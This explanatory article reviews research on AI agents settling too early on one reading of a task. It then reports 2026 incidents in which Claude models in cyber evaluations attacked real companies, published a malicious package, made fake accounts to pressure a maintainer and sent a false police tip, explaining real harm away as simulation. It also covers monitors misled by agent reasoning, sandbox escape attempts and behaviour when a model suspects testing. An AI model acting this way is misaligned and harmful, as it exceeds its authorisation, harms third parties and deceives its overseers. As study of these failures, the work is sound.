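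The value of a question in their method depends on how well the agent uses the answer. A model that keeps patching its first attempt after the user corrects it gains little from asking late, and would do better to ask before it writes an answer. When a conversation has already gone wrong, Laban and Hayashi advise users to start a new one with all their requirements in one message.

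## Agents that settle on one interpretation

The agents that Ji and colleagues tested guessed which branch to delete and saw nothing afterwards that could show the guess was wrong. Most agents do get such evidence, because they look things up and read the results. For example, an agent that has opened the biography of the wrong John Smith will soon be reading pages that don't fit the question. If it still assumes it has the right person, it has committed prematurely. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, tried to detect when an agent settles on an interpretation by running it many times on the same question and measuring how soon the runs became similar.

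### Ten runs of one question

Their agent follows a common pattern called ReAct, in which the model repeats three moves:

1. **Thought.** The model writes a short note about what to do next.
2. **Action.** It calls a tool. This agent could search for document titles, retrieve a document, or finish with an answer.
3. **Observation.** The program adds the tool's result to the text, and the model reads everything so far before its next thought.

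Each round of the three counts as one step, and a run could last up to 25 steps. The main model was Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 language model that doesn't write long reasoning traces. The 100 questions came from HotpotQA, a test whose questions usually require facts from more than one Wikipedia article.

The measurement worked as follows:

1. The agent attempted each question ten times, with some randomness.
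2. At the end of each step, the researchers recorded the model's hidden state, a list of one layer's 8,192 activations at the latest token.
3. They compared the hidden states of every pair of runs at the same step, using cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|).

This measure is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The researchers averaged it over the 45 possible pairs of the ten runs.

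4. They measured how much the complete runs varied by dividing the standard deviation of their lengths, in steps, by the average length. Runs of 5 and 25 steps give a high figure, and runs of 12 and 13 steps a low one.
5. They calculated the correlation between the two measures across questions.

Mehta and Datta intend the similarity to measure what they call "representational commitment." If the ten runs have nearly the same hidden state by step 4, the model has presumably settled on a way of handling the question. They use "premature commitment" only when settling prevents a useful revision.

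### What the similarity predicts

At step 4, the correlation between the similarity of hidden states and the variation across runs was −0.35 (95% interval −0.51 to −0.16), so questions with more similar hidden states had less variable runs. Similarity accounts for about 12% of the differences in variation (0.35 squared). The researchers found this result by searching 55 combinations of step and layer, and it remained statistically significant after a correction for the search. The correlation was also negative in two other models on the same questions, at −0.65 for Qwen-2.5-72B and −0.36 for Phi-3-Medium. On 50 questions from StrategyQA, a yes-or-no test, it was −0.83 for Llama at step 3. The researchers had predicted the direction, but they picked the best layer or step after seeing the results, which probably makes these correlations look somewhat stronger than they are.

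Step 4 may not be very early, since for about a third of the HotpotQA questions at most one usable run reached step 5. If all ten runs answer at step 4, their hidden states will probably be similar and their lengths will certainly be similar, whether or not the agent had settled on an interpretation beforehand.

The correlation was −0.57 on easy questions, which compare two things and have a yes-or-no answer. It was −0.02, effectively zero, on hard questions, which require the agent to follow a chain of facts. A wrong early choice would do more damage on the hard questions, so the measure fails on the questions where it would be most useful.

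Similarity in the retrieved text also explains much of the effect. Runs that retrieve the same documents have nearly the same input, so they tend to have similar hidden states and behave alike. The similarity of the retrieved text had a correlation of −0.63 with variation and predicted it better than the hidden states did. Once the researchers controlled for this similarity, the hidden states did not significantly improve the prediction (0.09).

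The similarity also doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It averaged 0.903 on the 62 questions that the agent mostly answered correctly and 0.932 on the 21 where it kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference that could be chance. However, strict scoring weakens this comparison. A later experiment used a more lenient method, under which the standard agent was consistently wrong on only 4 of the 100 questions and its accuracy was 92% instead of 70%. The agent's answers to many of the 21 questions were therefore probably right but in a different form, so we would expect the two averages to be close.

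### Telling the agent to commit

In the later experiment, Mehta and Datta compared three groups of runs that shared the same text through the third step. The first group then received an instruction to state a specific strategy and follow it. The instruction included the sentence "Do not change strategies or start over". The second group received filler of the same length, and the third received nothing.

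| Added text | Variation in run length | Similarity at step 4 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.112 | 0.922 | 92.3% |
| Filler | 0.132 | 0.979 | 90.2% |
| Instruction to commit | 0.095 | 0.995 | 90.8% |

The instruction cut variation by 28% compared with the filler, but slightly more than half of that gap arose because variation was higher with the filler than with no added text. The filler may have encouraged the runs to differ, since it told the agent to "work at your own pace and follow your reasoning". Compared with no added text, the instruction reduced variation by 15%, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. None of the differences in accuracy was significant.

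In the filler row, similarity went up, probably because every run now contained the same extra sentences, but the runs did not become steadier. So similar hidden states do not always mean that an agent has settled.

The instruction concerned the agent's strategy, and an agent can follow it whether or not it changes its interpretation of the question. The agent still gave wrong answers to all four questions it had consistently answered wrong, and right answers to 88 of the 89 it had consistently answered right. Mehta and Datta advise against using the instruction in practice because it can reinforce a wrong interpretation.

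The method can detect stability. With three partial runs per question, a classifier ranked a variable question above a stable one 81% of the time, though this figure appears to come from a test that left out the middle 60% of questions. A developer might use the classifier to decide which questions to run more times. The method can't show that the agent settled too soon, and Mehta and Datta acknowledge that they never observed an agent rejecting a correction.

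### Evidence that agents left unused

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, looked for ignored evidence in 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents share a task. Claude read each run in full and recorded where the mistake began and whether anything later contradicted it. In 68 runs (72%), contrary evidence appeared before the failure. Agents acted on it in only 7 of these. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it but carried on. In one such run, a checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

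These runs are much closer to premature commitment than similar hidden states are. But all of the runs failed, so they don't show how often agents notice contrary evidence and recover. Contradictions are also easier to spot in hindsight, and no human checked Claude's records. About a quarter of the mistakes were invented facts rather than misreadings. Even when agents did respond to trouble, they usually changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused it, and none of the responses fully removed the mistake.

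The starting belief may matter too. *DeepRewind* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent built on GPT-4o that searches the web and writes reports. Later evidence invalidated 31.7% of the conclusions the agent accepted along the way. The share was 24.0% when the agent started from the most plausible of five competing beliefs and 46.4% when it started from the least plausible. Some of that difference is unavoidable, because implausible beliefs are more often false. The figures count invalidated conclusions whether or not the agent then dropped them.

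### Where repeated runs part ways

In an earlier paper, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), Mehta compared runs by their actions instead of their hidden states, running four models ten times each on 200 HotpotQA questions. Llama's runs had diverged by step 2 on 50.5% of the questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The first search came before that, so Mehta concludes that it largely determines the course of a run. The 4% to 6% figures probably depend on a loose definition of what counts as the same action. In a separate pairwise comparison, Claude's runs agreed only 74% of the time at step 2, which would be impossible if they had diverged on only one question in twenty.

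Accuracy was 82% to 87% on questions where the runs took at most two different paths, and 41% to 65% where they took four or more. Question difficulty explains much of this gap. When Mehta controlled for it, the number of paths was no longer related to accuracy for Claude and was weakly related for GPT-5 and Llama.

Agreement between runs was still useful for deciding which answers to trust. Taking the majority answer of three runs raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 2 points. But requiring all three runs to agree before answering raised accuracy from 81.5% to 87.8% for Claude, from 79.6% to 88.1% for GPT-5 and from 73.6% to 87.2% for Llama, while leaving 38% to 46% of the questions unanswered. Gemini 3 Pro gained about one point.

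About one in eight of the unanimous answers from Claude, GPT-5 and Llama was wrong. Mehta attributes this to an early wrong action that commits the agent to a wrong path, so its runs repeat the mistake. The experiment doesn't test this, because nobody replaced the first action and reran the rest. Checking whether runs agree would miss a larger share of errors from Claude, the steadier model, which took a consistent path to 61% of its wrong answers, compared with 25% for Llama. Some of these errors may be scoring mistakes, such as marking "Pasek and Paul" wrong because the key had an ampersand.

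### The same failed fix, five times

In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), Mehta found the same pattern in programming, where spelling is less likely to explain mistakes. Four models each attempted 50 tasks five times. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects. A fix counted as successful if it passed the project's tests. Mehta calls a task a silent semantic failure if the agent submitted a fix on all five attempts and none passed.

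| Model | Runs that submitted a fix | Runs that passed | Silent failures, out of 50 tasks | Share of unsuccessful runs on those tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 | 16% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 | 80% |

If GPT-5's failures had fallen at random across the 50 tasks, all five runs would have failed on about 5% of them (0.56⁵), or two or three tasks. Instead, all five failed on 19. This could happen because some tasks are too hard for the model, so Mehta needed other evidence that the agent misunderstood the tasks.

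The clearest evidence is a bug report about Astropy, an astronomy library. Astropy silently converts a certain kind of array to another type when a user adds it to a table, and the right fix is to remove the conversion. Claude thought the task was to keep the conversion and add a warning. It spent 30 to 50 steps on each run and submitted a fix every time, but none of them worked. GPT-5 made the same mistake in about seven steps. Each new run started with the same misreading of the request, which is understandable because developers often warn users before they change how a library behaves.

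For the other tasks, Mehta relies mainly on the similarity of the failed fixes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the text of GPT-5's failed fixes for one task overlapped by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.01 for fixes to unrelated tasks. But any two fixes for the same bug will probably change the same few lines, even if both are correct, so a fairer comparison would be with successful fixes for the same task. An overlap of 0.27 is also some way from the paper's description of the fixes as "nearly identical".

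Every model failed the same eight tasks on every run. Mehta describes tasks of this kind as traps, where the obvious reading of the bug report leads away from the real fix. Alternatively, some of the tests may require something the report never mentioned, in which case a reasonable fix would also fail on all five runs. Mehta acknowledges that the tests can be incomplete.

A different study, *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026), suggests that misreading the task is not the usual problem. It checked statements that coding agents made while working and found that 5.5% of those about the task's requirements were wrong, compared with 13.5% and 14.7% for two kinds of statement about the code. The tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, which spells out the required behaviour in detail, so agents had less room to misread them. In two-thirds of the mistakes about requirements, the agent applied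 a requirement to too many cases or too few.

Mehta also tested whether agents notice that a bug has already been fixed. On ten tasks, the correct fix was in place before the agent started, but the agent still received the original bug report. All four models changed the code in 60% to 90% of their runs. Running the code would have shown that the bug was gone, so it looks like the agents kept their first reading despite contrary evidence. But the count includes any change, so an agent that only added a new test would have been marked as wrong.

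### Why agreement is a poor check

Agreement between runs is good evidence only if the runs would make different mistakes. Suppose that an agent is right 74% of the time on any task, and that its errors are independent but happen to produce the same wrong answer. If five runs agree, the chance that they are right is

0.74⁵ ÷ (0.74⁵ + 0.26⁵) = 0.995.

Now suppose instead that 20% of tasks invite a particular misreading, which the agent adopts 90% of the time, and that it is right 90% of the time on the other tasks. Its overall accuracy is still 74% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). But five runs are as likely to agree on a misreading in the first group as on a right answer in the second, so a unanimous answer is right only 80% of the time. Ten runs or a hundred would not raise this figure. (The numbers are invented.)

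The gap between 99.5% and 80% comes entirely from the shared misreading. Resampling a trace runs into the same problem with shared readings.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found that highly consistent answers can still be wrong. GPT-4.1 answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. On 77% of the questions, at least 80% of its answers matched, and the majority answer was wrong on 48% of those. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was less consistent, and its majority answer was wrong on 36% of the questions where at least 80% of its answers matched. The questions were multiple choice, which makes agreement more likely. Accuracy fell sharply when Ding shuffled the options in a separate check, so some of the agreement probably came from a preference for certain answer positions.

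Reasoning seems to make wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran two Qwen3 models on five tests with thinking on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match with thinking on. For the 8B model on MATH-500, the matching rate was 51% with thinking and 38% without. Thinking also made the models right more often, which left fewer problems where voting among sampled answers could go wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The tests used single questions without tools. An agent's runs might agree more because they retrieve the same documents, or less because each step gives them another chance to diverge.

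A better check doesn't depend on the agent's own reading of the problem. In Mehta's coding experiments, requiring the agent to state its understanding of the bug before editing changed Claude's success rate only from 65.2% to 64.8% and GPT-5's from 44.4% to 46.0%. An agent that has misread the bug report will presumably write down its misreading. When GPT-5 had to write a failing test first, its success rate was 44.0%, though its silent failures fell from 19 tasks to 16. If the agent bases the test on a wrong reading, the test will pass once the agent has made the wrong fix.

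The project's own tests caught these mistakes because the tests were written by other people, but most everyday tasks have no such tests. Claude annotated 95 failed runs and judged that in 70 of them a separate reviewer could have caught the problem by reading evidence the agents had left unused. Nobody has rerun those tasks with such a reviewer, and a reviewer built on the same model might misread the task in the same way.

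## Claude's security tests on real systems

In 2026, several of Anthropic's Claude models broke into computer systems belonging to real organisations, which they had misread as part of a security exercise. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, attributed the break-ins mostly to a false belief. After further experiments on the transcripts, Anthropic published a reassessment on 9 September that blamed the models' reasoning much more.

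### What the prompt led the models to expect

The incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, which test how well a model can attack computer systems. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information called the flag. Irregular, an outside company, built the exercises. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected to the internet. The prompt set no limits on where to look for the flag, and the models ran without the safeguards that block cyberattacks in released products.

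Anthropic found three incidents in a review of 141,006 runs. It later found a fourth, and a wider search of about 481 million transcripts turned up no others as serious. The four incidents involved seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

Given that prompt, it was reasonable for a model to assume at first that everything it reached was part of the exercise. If there is no internet, a website that loads must be simulated. Exercises of this kind often include realistic details, so a target's realism is only weak evidence that it is real. Many of Claude's training environments were also simulations, where the same conclusion would have been correct.

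To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the prompt makes a model 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and each new observation is independent and twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. The odds of being on the real internet start at 1 to 99 and double with each observation, so the probability reaches 56% after seven observations and 91% after ten. A misleading prompt can therefore justify a wrong first reading for a while, but not after hundreds of contrary observations.

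But if the model assumes that the simulation copies the real internet perfectly, every observation is equally likely in the simulation and on the real internet, so no evidence can correct its reading. A perfect copy would be extraordinarily hard to build, though, so a model should need good evidence before assuming that it is inside one.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) advised the company's testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". An instruction still applies if the model finds a working connection, but a false claim that there is no connection gives the model a reason to explain it away.

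### How each model handled the evidence

Claude Opus 4.7 had to find the name of a user of a fictional company's chat application. After about 1,800 unsuccessful actions against the intended target, it searched elsewhere and found a real company with almost the same name. In its trace it called the website and the users in its database real. But it assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because the names matched and it could reach the site from the exercise network. It downloaded user records, deleted an account, and carried on until it lost access. The model attacked this company in four runs, and in each it recognised at some point that the system was real but continued.

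Opus 4.7 therefore revised only part of its first reading. It no longer thought the target was simulated, but it still assumed it had permission to attack.

Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, reached the internet after about 30 actions. It soon decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software, expecting the fictional company's computers to install it. At action 81 it noticed that the registry's defences against automated sign-ups looked like those on the real internet. It then wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution".

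After identifying the problem, Mythos 5 convinced itself again that it was in a simulation. It didn't recognise the certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for a website's identity, although they were genuine. It also took the machines' 2026 date as a sign of staging. It never revisited this conclusion. To register an account, it spent hundreds of actions looking for an email address and a phone number, and tried to get money to pay for the phone number. About 1,300 actions after doubting the simulation, it published the package.

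PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but fifteen outside machines had already installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them. Mythos 5 took the machines for scripted actors in the exercise, and it used credentials leaked by one of them to enter that company's database.

An unreleased research model, roughly as capable as Mythos 5, lost its target when the target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model reached the public internet. Unlike Mythos 5, it tested whether the internet was real, using about 50,000 tokens, and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica. It then assumed neighbouring machines were other contestants' targets and broke into one of them. At action 1,238, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the system out of scope, and stopped.

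The fourth incident, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it. It tried to give up seven more times. It also broke into an unrelated organisation's machine, believing the machine was part of the exercise. It never described its environment as simulated but, like Opus 4.7, it misread what the exercise covered.

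### From false belief to motivated reasoning

In July, Anthropic argued that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which the model itself fails to act as its developers intend. It said the models had a false but arguably reasonable belief about where they were. The company was somewhat encouraged that the research model, the newest of the three it had identified by then, had stopped without prompting.

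A reply on the forum LessWrong, *claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, called for more careful thinking about a model's beliefs when its reasoning may be motivated, meaning that it argues for a conclusion because the conclusion permits something it is inclined to do. At the end of August, Anthropic named motivated reasoning as a probable cause, along with recklessness, by which it meant a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. It still held that the set-up had contributed.

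The September reassessment calls motivated reasoning "biased reasoning". In it, Anthropic also wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* still gave the simpler account, that the model believed what its environment had wrongly indicated.

These explanations predict different responses to clearer evidence that the target is real. If a model attacks because it sincerely believes the target is a simulation, stronger evidence should weaken that belief and reduce the attacks. If the model's drive to finish the task shapes how it interprets the situation, it should mostly respond to stronger evidence by finding new arguments for continuing, or by admitting that the harm might be real and attacking anyway. Under both explanations, the model should stop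 once the evidence is conclusive, so the most informative tests use evidence that is strong but not conclusive.

### Editing the transcripts

Anthropic ran such tests by editing the transcripts and then resampling from them. The table gives the share of continuations in which the model kept going. The shares aren't directly comparable between models because the researchers counted different actions over different lengths of time.

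| Model | Change to the transcript | Kept going (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | None | about 45 |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | about 45 |
| Mythos 5 | Flat statement that the host was on the public internet | 0 |
| Research model | None | 94.5 |
| Research model | Real company's name replaced by an invented one | 100 |
| Research model | Neutral statement at the start of its reasoning | 86 |
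| Research model | Statement at the start of its reasoning that the target was real | 0 |
| Opus 4.7 | None | about 69 |
| Opus 4.7 | Record showing a long-established business | about 67 |
| Opus 4.7 | Notice on the system that access was not permitted | about 23 |
| Opus 4.7 | Operator's note prohibiting access | 0 |

The Mythos 5 rows come mainly from the point where the model was about to commit to publishing the package. The added signs raised the share of continuations in which it wrote that the internet might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it continued the attack just as often. In one continuation it wrote that the registry looked real, or else like a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless". This is hard to explain as an honest mistake, because greater doubt did not make the model attack less often.

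The false-belief account could still hold if a model can mention a possibility without taking it seriously. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real people or systems, it acknowledged that they might in 17% of the continuations with added signs and 10% of those without. That difference is within the margin of error, so the signs may barely have changed what the model believed. Mythos 5 may have been so sure of the simulation that only the flat statement could change its mind. But even after that statement, it looked for a simulated place to publish the package in 22% of the continuations.

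The research model's actions followed its reading of the situation more closely. It always stopped when its reasoning began by stating that the target was real, and never when it began by stating that the internet was simulated. But its decision to stop, which had encouraged Anthropic in July, was partly luck. When the researchers restarted it from the point where it had recognised the company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would need about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping. If its decisions to continue were strongly linked, it might never have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

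In another test, the researchers changed the research model's instructions to let it end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment made the task impossible. It then gave up every time within four turns of discovering that its target was down. When the researchers showed it only unambiguous evidence that the internet was real, it left the real systems alone but always began looking for simulated targets. A model that has to keep going needs a target it can legitimately attack, and treating the environment as a simulation provided one.

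Evidence that the company was real made no difference to Opus 4.7, as we'd expect from a model that already knew this, but evidence about permission did. When asked directly, Opus 4.7 said it had authorisation in 75% of samples, but when the researchers then asked who had granted it, the model always conceded that it had none. It raised the question of permission unprompted in only 1.5% of the replays. This looks more like carelessness about an assumption than a determined effort to defend it.

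### The pull of recent actions

In another experiment, the researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope, without addressing whether the model was acting on real systems. They placed it close to points where Mythos 5 had taken harmful actions. Without a reminder, the model never stopped. When the reminder was the last thing in the text, it stopped 90% of the time. The rate fell to 55% when one turn of the model's own activity followed the reminder, 45% with two turns, and 40% with three.

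Opus 4.7 and the research model showed the same pattern. The simplest explanation is that a model's own recent actions strongly influence what it does next, much as an image model's written reasoning could outweigh the picture. A mistaken belief that the internet was simulated can't explain the pattern, because the reminder ruled out unnamed systems whether or not they were real. A deliberate wish to ignore the rules doesn't explain it well either, since the model mostly obeyed at first. Anthropic suspects that the influence of recent actions also affected how Mythos 5 interpreted new evidence.

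### Judging the evidence out of context

To test whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet, the researchers showed fresh copies of the model each tool result from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. In the original run, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real in only three cases, about 1%. It described 72% as part of the simulation and didn't address the question for the rest. For the research model, the comparison covered only its long deliberation. It judged 66% of the results to be real when they were shown out of context, compared with 31% in the original trace.

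These gaps show that the models had the knowledge they needed, as GPT-4 did when it rejected its own false factors in a fresh session. They don't by themselves show that the reasoning was motivated, because the fresh copies lacked the surrounding context. That context would have included the prompt's claim that there was no internet, which would have led a reasonable reader to judge more of the results to be simulated. But the prompt was present throughout the run, so it can't easily explain changes over time.

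The researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after it committed itself to publishing the package, it acknowledged the possibility in up to about 88% of answers. The figure was about 15% by action 250 and close to zero by the time it published the package. Mythos 5 was therefore most open to doubt near the beginning, and it became less willing to question its reading after choosing a plan that depended on it. Software twice replaced the earlier text with a summary to save space, a process called compaction. The figure fell after the first compaction and rose to about 40% after the second, so the summaries didn't have a consistent effect.

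The model's answers also depended on how the researchers asked. When they described the question as a private note that no operator would read, it acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time, compared with 13% otherwise. When it gave a chance of real harm, such as 10%, and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, Mythos 5 gave a 5% chance that its target was real. When challenged, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less without any new evidence. This is the clearest sign that Mythos 5 was fitting its estimate to the action. It resembles the advocacy that Jo described in the car-wash traces, where a model finds reasons for an answer it has already settled on.

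The research model was more candid when asked about its deliberation. It acknowledged at least some bias in every answer, and in 28% of them it switched to concluding that the internet was real.

### What the activations add

The researchers also looked for signs that Mythos 5 had doubts it didn't write down. They used a natural language autoencoder, which produces a written description of a model's activations, and the template lens (T-lens), which scores how closely an activation resembles the typical activation before a given word.

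Where Claude called the environment simulated in its trace, the T-lens showed activations linked to words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. In 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the trace explicitly described the environment as simulated, the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that it was real. In 103 of 2,430 answers to follow-up questions (4%), the descriptions consistently referred to rationalisation, such as "building a justification for continuing".

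Anthropic treats these results as weak. The autoencoder can invent details. Its description may also only restate the text, since a model that writes out an argument for continuing is building a justification. The control for the T-lens shows a real but small difference. It would be useful to compare the 19% with how often the tool describes an environment as real when the model is actually in a simulation. The researchers found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

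The written reasoning misled another model. Anthropic ran its offline monitor, a Claude model that reviews transcripts for sabotage and reckless behaviour, on the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could see the agent's reasoning and about 50% when the reasoning was removed. A monitor that reads the reasoning can therefore adopt the agent's misreading of the situation, as could a separate reviewer who relied on the agent's account of events.

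Most of the evidence on these four incidents comes from Anthropic, which made the models. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript so that others could analyse it, and signed an agreement with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation. METR has not yet published its findings on the incidents. Its report of 5 November is about Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own research, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes that report as separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents.

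### Where the habit may have come from

Anthropic didn't find a single cause in Mythos 5's training, but it found milder versions of the same argument. In about 0.025% of training episodes, the model justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour by arguing that the website or application was fake. In one, it paid for tickets with a colleague's card because "it's a sandbox anyway". Many of these episodes were computer-use tasks where a flaw had made the intended solution impossible. The model was right that the systems were fake, so training gave it no experience of the argument leading to real harm.

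The rate fell during training, which suggests that training didn't reward the behaviour directly. Anthropic's decision to leave out certain training tasks may have mattered more. In these tasks, a legitimate obstacle made success impossible, and the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with the tasks and one without, and released the one without because employees found it more usable. The company now calls leaving them out a mistake.

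In a later experiment, it restarted the training of Mythos 5 from a midpoint with a broader set of such tasks. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 on a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released version. Each average covers only 12 scenarios, and a language model did the grading.

The score doesn't explain why Mythos 5 behaved so much worse than its predecessors. Opus 4.7 averaged more than 4.5 on the same scale, yet in a simulated version of the hacking exercises it took a severely harmful action in 22% of runs, compared with 82% for Mythos 5. To do this much harm, a model probably needs both a tendency to explain away evidence and a willingness to go to great lengths to complete a task.

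### An incident with the internet switched on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access, so an accidental connection does not explain what they did. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), AISI's report of 4 August covered 122 runs of one cyber challenge. In ten of them, agents took unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no resulting harm, and it accepted that its own design choices had to some degree enabled the behaviour.

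In the most severe case, according to AISI (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer didn't accept it. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment, published alongside AISI's on 23 October.

According to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5*, AISI researchers also told the model explicitly that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, and the rate of attacks did not fall. Several times the model stated that an attack would be harmful and went ahead. Yet in its reasoning it often wrongly concluded that its targets were simulated.

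This is worse than the September result, where a flat statement always stopped Mythos 5 from publishing the package by its original route. Neither a false belief nor motivated reasoning, as set out above, predicts that a model will continue after such a statement. The model may not have accepted what the researchers told it, in which case almost no evidence could have changed its reading. Or its reading may no longer have mattered, and it would have attacked a target it knew to be real. The cases where it admitted the harm and continued favour the second possibility. Differences in the statement's wording or position may also explain part of the contrast with September, since the scope reminders worked much better when they came last in the text.

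Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the transcript from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. But AISI found that other models also carried out unauthorised attacks of this kind in simulated tests.

### Better behaviour or better detection of tests

Anthropic had already compared Mythos 5 with two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, in September. Some tests replayed the original transcripts up to a key decision and recorded whether the new model declined to take the next harmful step. Others placed the models in new simulated scenarios, including exercises that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. All figures are percentages, and the replay figures are approximate.

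| Model | Declined in Mythos 5's transcript | Declined in the research model's transcript | Severe harm in simulated exercise | Tried to escape the sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 23 | 38 | 82 | 59 |
| Opus 5 | 100 | 0 | 31 | 15 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 85 | 75 | 33 | 0 |

A sandbox is an isolated environment that a model isn't supposed to leave. Both newer models did much better than Mythos 5 in most of these tests, though Opus 5 failed almost every time on the research model's transcript. The improvement over older models is less clear. In the simulated exercise, Opus 4.6 took a severely harmful action in 21% of runs and Opus 4.7 in 22%, both lower rates than those of the two newest models.

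According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they are aware of being evaluated. In September, Anthropic had credited changes in training, but warned that future models might recognise tests and behave better during them.

The simulated exercise makes this hard to settle. A model that suspects it is being tested may act cautiously if it infers that someone is checking its conduct, or attack if it infers that no real person can be harmed. The transcripts showed the second effect, as the two newer models took severely harmful actions only after writing that the environment was simulated. They reached that conclusion less often than Mythos 5. Because the environment really was simulated, Anthropic couldn't treat every such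 case as biased reasoning.

The transcripts can't rule out the first effect, since a model might recognise a test without writing it down. A fairer test would show the same model two versions of a scenario that differ only in how realistic they look. The model should behave equally well in both if its restraint came from training, and worse in the more realistic one if its restraint came from noticing tests. This would work only if the realistic version fooled the model, and Anthropic says that this is difficult to achieve.

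### A practice form and a real one

Anthropic later reported smaller mistakes about what was real in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. Models had exploited a basic software flaw, worked around access restrictions, or submitted sensitive forms on real websites. Anthropic judged that these cases were significantly less severe than the earlier incidents and had minimal effects.

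Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes a case in which an unreleased research model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, or the model accidentally closed it, and the model submitted the real form instead. In another evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, had instructions to stop before the final submission but submitted several times because it expected another confirmation page.

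Haiku 4.5 also sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide while working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The tip mentioned a sighting of someone matching the suspect's description, although the page gave no description. Judging by the transcript, Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content rather than trying to deceive anyone. Its instructions didn't forbid submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, but Anthropic took two months to find and report it, a delay the department called "unacceptable".

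Each of these mistakes took a single step, and the model had no chance to reconsider once it had submitted a form, so they tell us little about whether the models would have held on to a wrong reading. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic has cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations, a remedy that doesn't depend on the model's judgement.
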